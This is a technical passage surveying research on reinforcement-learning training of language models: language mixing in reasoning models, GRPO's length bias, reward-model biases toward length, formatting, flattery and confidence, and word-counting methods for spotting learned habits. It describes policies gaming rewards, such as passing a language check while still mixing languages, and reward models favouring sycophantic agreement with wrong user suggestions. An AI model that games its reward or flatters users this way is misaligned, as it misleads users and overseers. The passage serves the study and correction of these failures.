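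DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency steadily worsened during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance was slightly lower. DeepSeek presents the comparison as curves for a single model, so the size of the drop is hard to quantify.

The full-sized model lost much more accuracy at an earlier stage. An intermediate version scored 59.0% on AIME, and DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small set of fine-tuning examples. The score recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the consistency reward, and the final DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8%. Other parts of the training changed too, but the reward didn't prevent strong results. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that Magistral, a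 reasoning model from the French company Mistral, became much more consistent with minimal loss of performance.

### Forcing a model to reason in one language

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested whether mixing languages helps by preventing it in QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the model 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English versions. It mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese versions, switching about seven times per problem on average, but on only 0.6% of the English ones. When they blocked English words in its responses to the Chinese versions, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

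Some language switches look useful. In one response, the model used the English word "undefined" for a division by zero. The word takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. In other cases, the model switched languages completely after getting stuck, and often still failed.

Li and colleagues call language mixing a "strategic reasoning behavior", but the model may simply have been using its stronger language. It solved 92.6% of the English versions of the problems and 90.6% of the Chinese versions. On a different set of 118 problems from China's college entrance exam, it did better in Chinese (87.7% against 84.3%), and blocking English raised its accuracy. The team acknowledges that blocking words can itself hurt performance by forcing the model away from the phrasing it would normally use.

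In a finer experiment, the team blocked or forced individual switches and checked whether the final answer changed. Of the 2,144 switches in the test set for the 500 problems, 241 helped, 204 hurt and 1,699 made no difference. The team then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity which switches would help. Using it to control switching raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 points on the exam problems. But each exam test set held only about 24 problems, so the second gain is less than one extra correct answer per test.

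*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) further supports the stronger-language explanation. It kept each mathematics problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English or Chinese. This change alone raised accuracy about as much as directly editing the model's internal activity had in earlier work. However, the answers also tended to come in the new language, so fewer were both correct and in the language requested. Conversely, *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting a model to reason in a particular language made its reasoning more readable but less accurate.

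Observational studies suggest that the kind of mixing matters. For *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 reasoning texts from 15 models in 18 languages, then more than 80,000 from a second set of experiments. Overall, correct answers were more common when the reasoning was mainly in English and the borrowed words had the right meaning. Very frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, though not significantly in the first collection. Mixing that a language-model judge rated as more fluent was also associated with worse answers. In *x1* (2026), a study of models that choose a language to think in, responses with increased mixing had slightly higher net benefits, one of them only 0.26%.

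These are correlations, and harder problems can produce both more switching and more errors. Together with the blocking experiments, they suggest that access to English often helps and that many individual switches have no effect.

### Whether reinforcement learning favors mixing

Li and colleagues also looked for a direct link between language mixing and reward. They gave English mathematics problems to checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from different points in a GRPO run.

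| Training step | Responses with mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher, so GRPO would have made them more common. This advantage had reversed by step 1,200, although the team describes it as consistent. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample. The amount of mixing is surprising because the same team found none in larger DeepSeek-R1 models on English prompts.

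Sorting responses by reward would have made the language mixing only slightly easier to find. If the scores are treated as shares of correct answers, mixed-language responses made up 25% of all responses at the start and about 34% of the correct ones. By step 1,800, every response was mixed. Chinese characters are easy to spot in an English solution, so a few random samples would probably have been enough to reveal the mixing.

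Training on right-or-wrong answers doesn't always increase mixing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model that had already learned to reason in Greek still did so in 98.22% of its responses after reinforcement learning without any language reward, slightly more than before. In *AdaMame* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised a small model's share of mixed responses only from 34.6% to 35.4%. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that R1-Zero drifted because reinforcement learning trained it on novel reasoning tasks. This might explain the Greek result, since fine-tuning had already taught that model to reason in Greek.

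Even the evidence from R1-Zero is inconsistent. On Chinese problems, Li and colleagues found language mixing in 10.9% of its responses, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 was trained with the consistency reward. They suspect their sampling method explains this result, since it always picked the most probable next token, while DeepSeek sampled more randomly during training.

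On this evidence, language mixing looks mainly like a by-product. If switching to English leads to a correct answer, the policy gets its reward by doing the task better. Mixing would count as reward hacking only if it raised the reward and the designers also wanted readable reasoning. The original reward for R1-Zero didn't measure readability.

### Passing a language check

A model rewarded for language consistency can learn to exploit the language check. *AdaMame* warns that a common check identifies only a response's main language, so a response can receive a perfect score of 1.0 despite substantial switching. M-Thinker, an earlier project, gave reward only to responses that passed a language check. Its models switched languages in more than twice as many responses as *AdaMame*'s own model. This is consistent with the M-Thinker models having learned to pass the check while still mixing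 languages, but the two projects' training also differed in other ways.

DeepSeek's word count is harder to satisfy this way because every foreign word lowers it slightly. Other teams have changed the weight given to language. *Show Your Work in Swahili* describes the medical model CURE-Med, whose reward weights correctness at 0.65, language at 0.30 and format at 0.05, so a correct, well-formatted answer in the wrong language earns 0.70. *LANG* (2026) gives that answer zero because it rewards only answers that meet all three requirements. This removes any gain from switching languages to get the answer right, but a correct solution in the wrong language then gives the policy no more training signal than a failed one.

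### Why GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, and DeepSeek interpreted the change as the model learning to reason more carefully. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that a bias in GRPO may also contribute to the growth in length.

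The bias comes from averaging over the tokens in each response. If $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$ and $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, each of its tokens receives a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

Suppose two wrong answers to the same question are 100 and 1,000 tokens long, and each has an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training pushes down the probability of each token in the long answer only a tenth as hard.

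Suppose the two wrong answers are identical until the short one ends. The update lowers the probability of ending there with a weight of 0.01, but lowers the probability of continuing with a weight of only 0.001, so the policy becomes more likely to continue.

GRPO favors longer responses when the policy is wrong but shorter ones when it is right, because each token in a short correct answer is reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that training only on correct answers therefore favors shorter responses, while training only on wrong ones encourages longer responses.

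The long wrong answers score zero, just as the short ones do, so they aren't exploits. The bias toward them comes from the training algorithm, not from a reward model that scores long answers higher. Reading high-reward samples would not reveal the problem, since these answers rank at the bottom. A team can find it by plotting the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately.

### Correcting the length bias

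Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum permitted length. Each token in the two wrong answers then gets the same weight. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. That division had given extra weight to questions the policy nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems. At first, responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO the growth leveled off. On benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so the extra length under GRPO brought no visible benefit. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO,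 and it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations and found that all of them divided by response length, even though PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers copied the division from pretraining, where every training text is packed to the same length, so dividing by it is harmless.

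It is less clear how much the bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's response length. The GRPO formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length, although the training code may have differed. DeepSeek also notes that PPO usually applies a KL penalty at every token, which can discourage long responses, while GRPO handles the penalty separately.

Some of the extra length was probably useful. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length to 65,536 tokens late in training, response length and accuracy jumped. But reflective-sounding phrases are weak evidence of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues found them in the base model before any reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero's responses weren't necessarily more accurate when they contained them.

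Later work has continued to account for length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* used the corrected algorithm to repeat its comparison of training on correct and wrong answers. It found the same performance trends, so the length bias didn't explain them. *RPO* (2026), a method for faster training on partial responses, adds a reward that takes length into account. With this reward, RPO was more accurate than GRPO on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, performance sometimes fell. Because the reward depends on length, the policy could learn to cut useful reasoning as well as padding.

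### Summaries that turned into numbers

Sometimes the metrics show a failure before anyone reads an output. In *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Ishan Mukherjee describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward for a response of $L$ characters was

$$r = -\,|20 - L|$$

Any text of exactly 20 characters would have earned the highest possible reward, zero, whether or not it summarized the post. The policy never found this easy solution and instead began filling its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers. If each token was a single digit, every response was 256 characters long and scored −236.

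Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, all eight responses to each prompt were getting the same reward, so every advantage was zero. The mean reward and the spread of rewards within groups went flat, while the KL divergence had risen sharply. These numbers were enough to show that training had failed.

Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, but the policy hadn't found a way to score well. It had collapsed into responses that scored very badly.

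The KL divergence was a useful warning only briefly. With no advantages left, only the KL penalty still drove the updates, and it soon brought the divergence down to about 0.05, where it stayed. Someone who checked only that number later in the run might have thought the policy was close to normal. The flat rewards still showed that the policy had stopped learning, and the logged responses showed that it was writing numbers.

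## Audits of what reward models pay for length, formatting, hedges and praise

Training reports seldom isolate the feature that earned the reward. When answers grow longer, the reward model may favor length, the longer answers may be better, or the training algorithm may itself favor length. An audit narrows down the cause by scoring selected texts with a trained reward model and comparing the results. This requires no training run, so a team can do it before starting reinforcement learning.

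### Two audit designs

The simpler design uses correlation. An auditor collects many outputs, marks those that have a certain feature, and compares average rewards. For a feature $W$ and reward $R$, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write the difference as

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

The other design edits an answer so that only the feature changes. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the versions with and without it, the effect is

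$$\mathbb{E}[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))]$$

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and a reward model gives the answer "Nine minutes for a firm yolk" 1.2 points. If it gives an edited version, "Great question! Nine minutes for a firm yolk," 1.7 points, the compliment added 0.5 points, because nothing else changed. Under the formula used to train reward models, that gap means people are predicted to prefer the flattering version 62% of the time. An auditor repeats the test on many prompts and reports the average gap, or how often the edited version scores higher.

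Correlation could give the opposite result. Suppose the policy mostly compliments people who ask hard questions, and its answers to hard questions score badly. Answers with compliments might average 0.9 and answers without them 1.3, even though each compliment adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of question difficulty, but the answers with compliments might still differ in other ways, such as length.

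Testing a reward model by editing samples can also give false results. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should affect a review's score, but its first letter shouldn't. As they added more typos, the correlation increasingly suggested that opening vowels lowered the score. Comparing reviews before and after a single edit gave the same false result, because GPT-4o corrected the typos while changing the opening. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the edit.

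Reber and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4o rewrite the edited review so that it began with a vowel again, then comparing the two rewrites. Both had clean spelling and scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel was zero. The method relies on the rewriter making the same incidental changes in both directions. This is less certain for length, because a model that lengthens an answer has to add content, which may be useful. On leading reward models of the time, the measured effect of length was much smaller with double rewriting than with correlation. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method.

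### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed how much of an apparent improvement could come from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks, sorted the outputs from before and after training into groups of similar length, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained policies with a reward that ignored content:

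$$r = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
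| Win rate when picking the starting model's longest answer of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On web questions and conversation, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer answers on average than the length-trained policy did, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

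Some recent reward models penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. On school arithmetic problems, each model compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct solutions from 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, picked the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above it. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

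Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B among the models that overcorrected for length. Correlation alone would have missed this, because the model's scores on RewardBench 2 still had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length.

In ordinary chat, current reward models still often choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. It used only votes where the user chose the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with the users 33% of the time on average, with a range of 20% to 51%. A small model from the Skywork series agreed 23% of the time. These figures exaggerate the bias, because the test leaves out every vote for a longer answer and some of the votes it includes reflect one person's taste. But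 agreement that far below half is hard to explain without some preference for length or formatting.

The two results are compatible because padding a correct arithmetic solution adds no information, while a longer chat answer often contains more. A team that audits its reward model only on mathematics could therefore miss a length bias in chat.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers containing a formatting pattern, removed only that pattern, and had graders choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often each grader chose the version with the pattern. A tie counts as half a win, so a grader with no preference would score 50%.

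| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |

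Six of the seven graders strongly favored bold text, but their preferences on emojis varied. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, showed almost no preference on lists and emojis but chose bold text 98% of the time. An audit of one grader therefore provides little information about others.

Newer reward models can still score a well-formatted wrong answer above a plainer correct one. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, Liu and colleagues' five reward models averaged 52.5% accuracy, close to guessing. *SteerRM* (2026) traces part of this to features inside a reward model that respond to Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. Suppressing ten of these features improved the model's results on RM-Bench.

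In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to create pairs of answers to one-sentence questions, one with a list and one without. Four reward models chose the answer with the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 13% of pairs, so little of their preference for lists on these questions was a grading error.

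### Flattery, vagueness and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery, vagueness and jargon in the same way, with 100 pairs per feature and three human judgments per pair. One flattering edit added the opening "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" to an answer about exercise. A vague edit replaced a specific point about visceral fat and inflammation with broad claims that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

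The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon. They disagreed with people on more than half the pairs and chose the vague or jargon-filled version much more often than people did.

The reward models favored the flattering response slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. The reward models therefore favored flattery about as often as people did overall, but were poor at predicting when people would prefer it.

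The language-model judges Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version far more often, roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This fits the Rubicon result, in which a policy learned from such a judge to open with praise. The samples are small, and the human figures have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The four reward models also shared their training data, so their results aren't independent.

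Agreeing with a user's mistake is more harmful than praising a question. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model favored agreement with the wrong suggestion least often, in 24% of cases, and the old DeBERTa model did so most often, in 63%. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI still did so in 58%.

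### Hedges and warranted doubt

A hedge is useful when an answer is likely to be wrong and a nuisance when it appears on everything. To separate the two, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to both correct and incorrect answers. A good grader would rank the four versions in this order:

$$\text{correct, direct} \;\geq\; \text{correct, hedged} \;\geq\; \text{incorrect, hedged} \;\geq\; \text{incorrect, direct}$$

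All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. They also penalized hedges on correct answers so heavily that their accuracy in choosing those answers over incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that when identical responses were given different confidence scores, the reward models it tested favored higher confidence whether the response was good or bad.

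*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that the DeBERTa model penalizes expressions of uncertainty more than it rewards expressions of confidence. Given a question about a country's capital and only the opening of a reply, the model gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to confident ones such as "I'm certain it's", and −1.86 to hedged ones.

People's choices show a milder version of this pattern. In the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters were avoiding doubt rather than seeking certainty. In a separate trivia task, participants relied on nearly 90% of confident or plain openings, but after a hedge they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They were right to check, but a rater looking for a helpful answer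 might still mark the hedge down. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers another explanation, that people are more likely to believe confidently stated claims.

A grader can penalize doubt about a fact and still reward caution on a sensitive subject. This difference in prompts may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the therapy referrals and comforting boilerplate in Anthropic's early models. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for superficial clues to the label, found that apologetic refusals predicted the label with perfect precision on RewardBench 2's safety questions. If the label favors refusing a harmful request, a reward model can score well there just by recognizing an apology, even if it can't tell a necessary refusal from an automatic one.

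### Where the preferences come from

Some of these preferences come from the raters. Zhang and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users' preferred answers averaged 192 words and their rejected answers 160. In data from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, the averages were 325 and 239. GPT-4 also tended to favor emojis and links, but people did not.

Asking raters to score specific criteria may reduce their bias toward superficial features such as length. In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. The preferred answers were only 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% in the AlpacaEval data, and contained slightly fewer exclamation marks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the specific criteria, although the datasets also used different prompts and models.

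A reward model can exaggerate a small imbalance in its training data. In the three datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. After training, the models still made low-confidence predictions on most training pairs. Their confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly favored the longer answer.

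Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same pattern with other features. When only one answer in a training pair had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately created a preference for lists. They removed examples with lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs and trained a reward model on the rest, which scored the list version higher 51% of the time. Adding roughly 100 pairs in which the list version won raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%. A few hundred careless labels could therefore bias a reward model toward lists, at least when the rest of the data contains no lists to counteract them.

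### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time, but a policy trained on their choices may use lists almost every time, because it maximizes the score instead of matching the raters' proportions.

Suppose a reward model attributes the whole 65.5% preference to list formatting and adds the same bonus for lists on every prompt. This bonus is the log-odds of 65.5%, or about 0.64. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using a list by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. If the reference model used lists in 20% of its answers, the optimal policy would use them in more than 99%. The weaker preference for jargon corresponds to a bonus of 0.18, which would raise jargon from 20% of answers to 59%.

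Formatting is easier to change than content, and the same change raises the reward on almost any prompt, though a real policy may stop short of the optimum and a good reward model would learn when lists are useful. Zhang and colleagues saw formatting increase during training. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a policy that learned from fresh comparisons of its own answers used about as much bold text and as many lists as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass. Further rounds increased the formatting.

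### Corrections and their side effects

Balancing the training data by length can reduce a reward model's bias toward long answers, but it can also remove useful information. When Singhal and colleagues did this for web questions, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. For conversation, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing worked best on technical questions, where the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

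Penalizing length can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

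Lamparth and colleagues argue that training pressure moved from length to confidence. More simply, short answers may leave less room for doubt or for working out a fact. Either way, an audit of the corrected reward on fixed answers would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on fixed answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or does harm. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to make this distinction. They recommend testing a correction on at least two policies, through training or best-of-$n$ selection, and tracking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

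Counterfactual pairs can train a reward model not to treat a feature as making an answer better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. Further training on these pairs cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in general accuracy. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the original models had favored these no more than people did and the training overcorrected.

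Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and formatting, and penalized any correlation between the quality score and the amount of bold text or lists. The model's preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting the formatted examples also removed the preferences, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

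Other methods edit the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues find the direction in its internal activity that separates, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and subtract it. This reduced the length and hedging biases while lowering average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point. It didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

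Liu and colleagues choose which biases to correct for each new dataset, and they also tested the corrected reward model in training. A 4-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model but only to 285 with the corrected one, and a language-model judge rated the shorter answers better and less sycophantic. A second policy became less verbose and less sycophantic at about the same quality. These ratings didn't include overconfidence, the side effect that Lamparth and colleagues found.

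Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, help when the models make different mistakes, because random errors tend to cancel. A preference that the models share remains, as Bai and colleagues warned about their own pair of reward models. Averaging the graders that Zhang and colleagues tested might largely cancel their preferences about emojis but would keep their preference for bold text.

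### Features missing from the list

Most of these audits and corrections start with a list of known features. Liu and colleagues list seven, including length, hedging and emojis. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five, including the number of paragraph breaks. Some biases are harder to name. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

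*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find features that researchers did not list in advance. The method takes 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model and generates possible explanations for each difference in score. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model ranked that pair differently from people and if edits in both directions change the score as predicted. This resembles reading high-reward samples and then testing the reader's suspicion, but it starts from pairs that the model and people ranked differently instead of the highest scores. It would therefore miss an exploit that people also reward, such as the copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred.

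## Comparing word frequencies with the reference model

A team can compare word frequencies without first listing the features it suspects. It gives the policy and the reference model the same prompts, counts every word in both sets of answers, and ranks the words by how much their frequency changed. The ranking can show habits that nobody thought to look for as well as familiar ones.

Counting can also find habits too rare for a reader to notice. Suppose an odd word appears in 3% of the policy's answers and 0.3% of the reference model's. Someone who reads 20 random answers from the policy has about a 46% chance of seeing the word, and seeing it once wouldn't suggest a habit. In 40,000 answers from each model, the word appears in about 1,200 of the policy's and 120 of the reference model's, a difference far too large to be chance.

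### Sampling and counting

Both models should answer with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Otherwise a change in wording may come from the settings.

The reference model is the right baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning changed. Human writing is less suitable because the reference model may already have picked up a habit earlier in training. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. They warn that a high count alone doesn't establish a tic, since technical terms often need repeating and reassurance may suit someone who has shared a personal problem.

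Counting single words will find "goblin" but can miss "great question", because "great" and "question" are both common in ordinary answers. A team should therefore also count phrases of two to five words, and count the words and phrases in first sentences separately, since compliments and other stock openings appear there. It should count "delve" and "delves" as one word, so that one habit isn't split across several small counts, and include emojis, punctuation and formatting marks. If the policy writes longer answers than the reference model, the team should compare rates per million words, because with raw counts nearly every word will seem to have become more common.

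### Ranking the changes

Subtracting one frequency from the other tends to put common words at the top of the ranking, while dividing one by the other favors rare words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) demonstrated both problems in *Fightin' Words*, using US Senate speeches about abortion. The largest differences in frequency between the parties included "to", "the" and "of". Ratios ranked "April" above "baby" and related words, because the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for the "baby" words.

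Their solution is to estimate the ratio and then divide it by its uncertainty. Let $y_w^{\pi}$ and $y_w^{\text{ref}}$ be the number of times the policy and the reference model use a word $w$, and let $n^{\pi}$ and $n^{\text{ref}}$ be the total number of words each model wrote. The log-odds ratio is

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y_w^{\pi}+\alpha_w}{n^{\pi}+\alpha_0-y_w^{\pi}-\alpha_w} - \log\frac{y_w^{\text{ref}}+\alpha_w}{n^{\text{ref}}+\alpha_0-y_w^{\text{ref}}-\alpha_w}$$

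The prior, $\alpha_w$, is a number of imaginary uses added to both counts, and $\alpha_0$ is its total over all words. Monroe and colleagues set $\alpha_w$ in proportion to how common the word is in a larger body of text. This pulls both models' rates toward the word's usual rate, so it takes more evidence to show a difference. The z-score is approximately

$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^{\pi}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^{\text{ref}}+\alpha_w}}}$$

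Another ranking uses each word's share of the KL divergence between the two sets of word frequencies. If $p_w$ is the word's share of the policy's text and $q_w$ its share of the reference model's, the word contributes

$$p_w \log\frac{p_w}{q_w}$$

This divergence ignores word order, so it is not the figure that a training log reports.

Here is an invented example with 10 million words from each model. The prior counts as 1 million words, divided among the words in proportion to their combined frequency in the two samples.

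| | "goblin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses by the reference model | 120 | 500,000 |
| Uses by the policy | 1,200 | 505,000 |
| Ratio | 10 | 1.01 |
| z-score | 24 | 5 |
| Contribution to KL divergence | 0.00028 | 0.00050 |

The prior adds 66 uses to each count of "goblin", which gives a log-odds ratio of 1.92 with a standard error of 0.079. The prior affects rare words much more. If the policy used a word three times and the reference model never did, the log-odds ratio would be infinite without the prior, but with it the z-score is only about 1.2.

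"Goblin" has a much higher z-score than "the", but "the" contributes more to the KL divergence. This is partly an artifact of looking at one word at a time. When "the" takes up more of the text, other words must take up less, and their negative contributions cancel most of what "the" added. Using $p_w\log(p_w/q_w) - p_w + q_w$ as each word's contribution accounts for this without changing the total. "Goblin" then contributes 0.00017 and "the" contributes 0.0000025. The z-score and this adjusted contribution are therefore better for finding new habits.

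Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting common words before ranking because it would remove "her", an important word in a debate about abortion. Deleting common words from a policy's answers could hide a phrase made up entirely of them, such as "rather than".

A large z-score can still be misleading. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, about 2,500 would pass the usual cutoff of 1.96 by chance. Raising the cutoff to 4.9 reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But "the" still passes, because in samples this large even a 1% change is statistically significant. The team should also check whether the change is big enough to matter.

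The formula also treats every use of a word as independent, although a story about a goblin may use the word 20 times. If each answer containing the word in the example used it 20 times, the word would appear in 60 of the policy's answers and 6 of the reference model's. Counting answers instead of uses would then lower the z-score from 24 to about 5.

### Testing whether the reward favors a phrase

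A word's high rank isn't enough to show a reward hack, so the next step is to read some of the answers that contain it. If "goblin" appears mostly in answers about fantasy games, the two models may simply have written different stories, but if it appears in explanations of tax law, the policy has probably learned to use the word regardless of topic.

The team can then check the reward using rollouts it already has. With GRPO, some prompts will have outputs both with and without the phrase. If $X$ is the set of those prompts, the average difference in reward is

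$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left(\bar r_{\text{with}}(x)-\bar r_{\text{without}}(x)\right)$$

where each $\bar r$ is the mean reward of that prompt's outputs with or without the phrase. If several graders contribute to the reward, the team should calculate the difference for each one, because a small total may hide a large bonus from one grader.

As in the audits above, a positive difference may come from something else in the outputs that contain the phrase, so the team should also delete only the phrase and score those outputs again. If deleting "goblin" doesn't change the score, the grader may be rewarding a playful style that happens to include goblins. Training can still make the word more common, because it reinforces the whole output.

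### OpenAI's goblins

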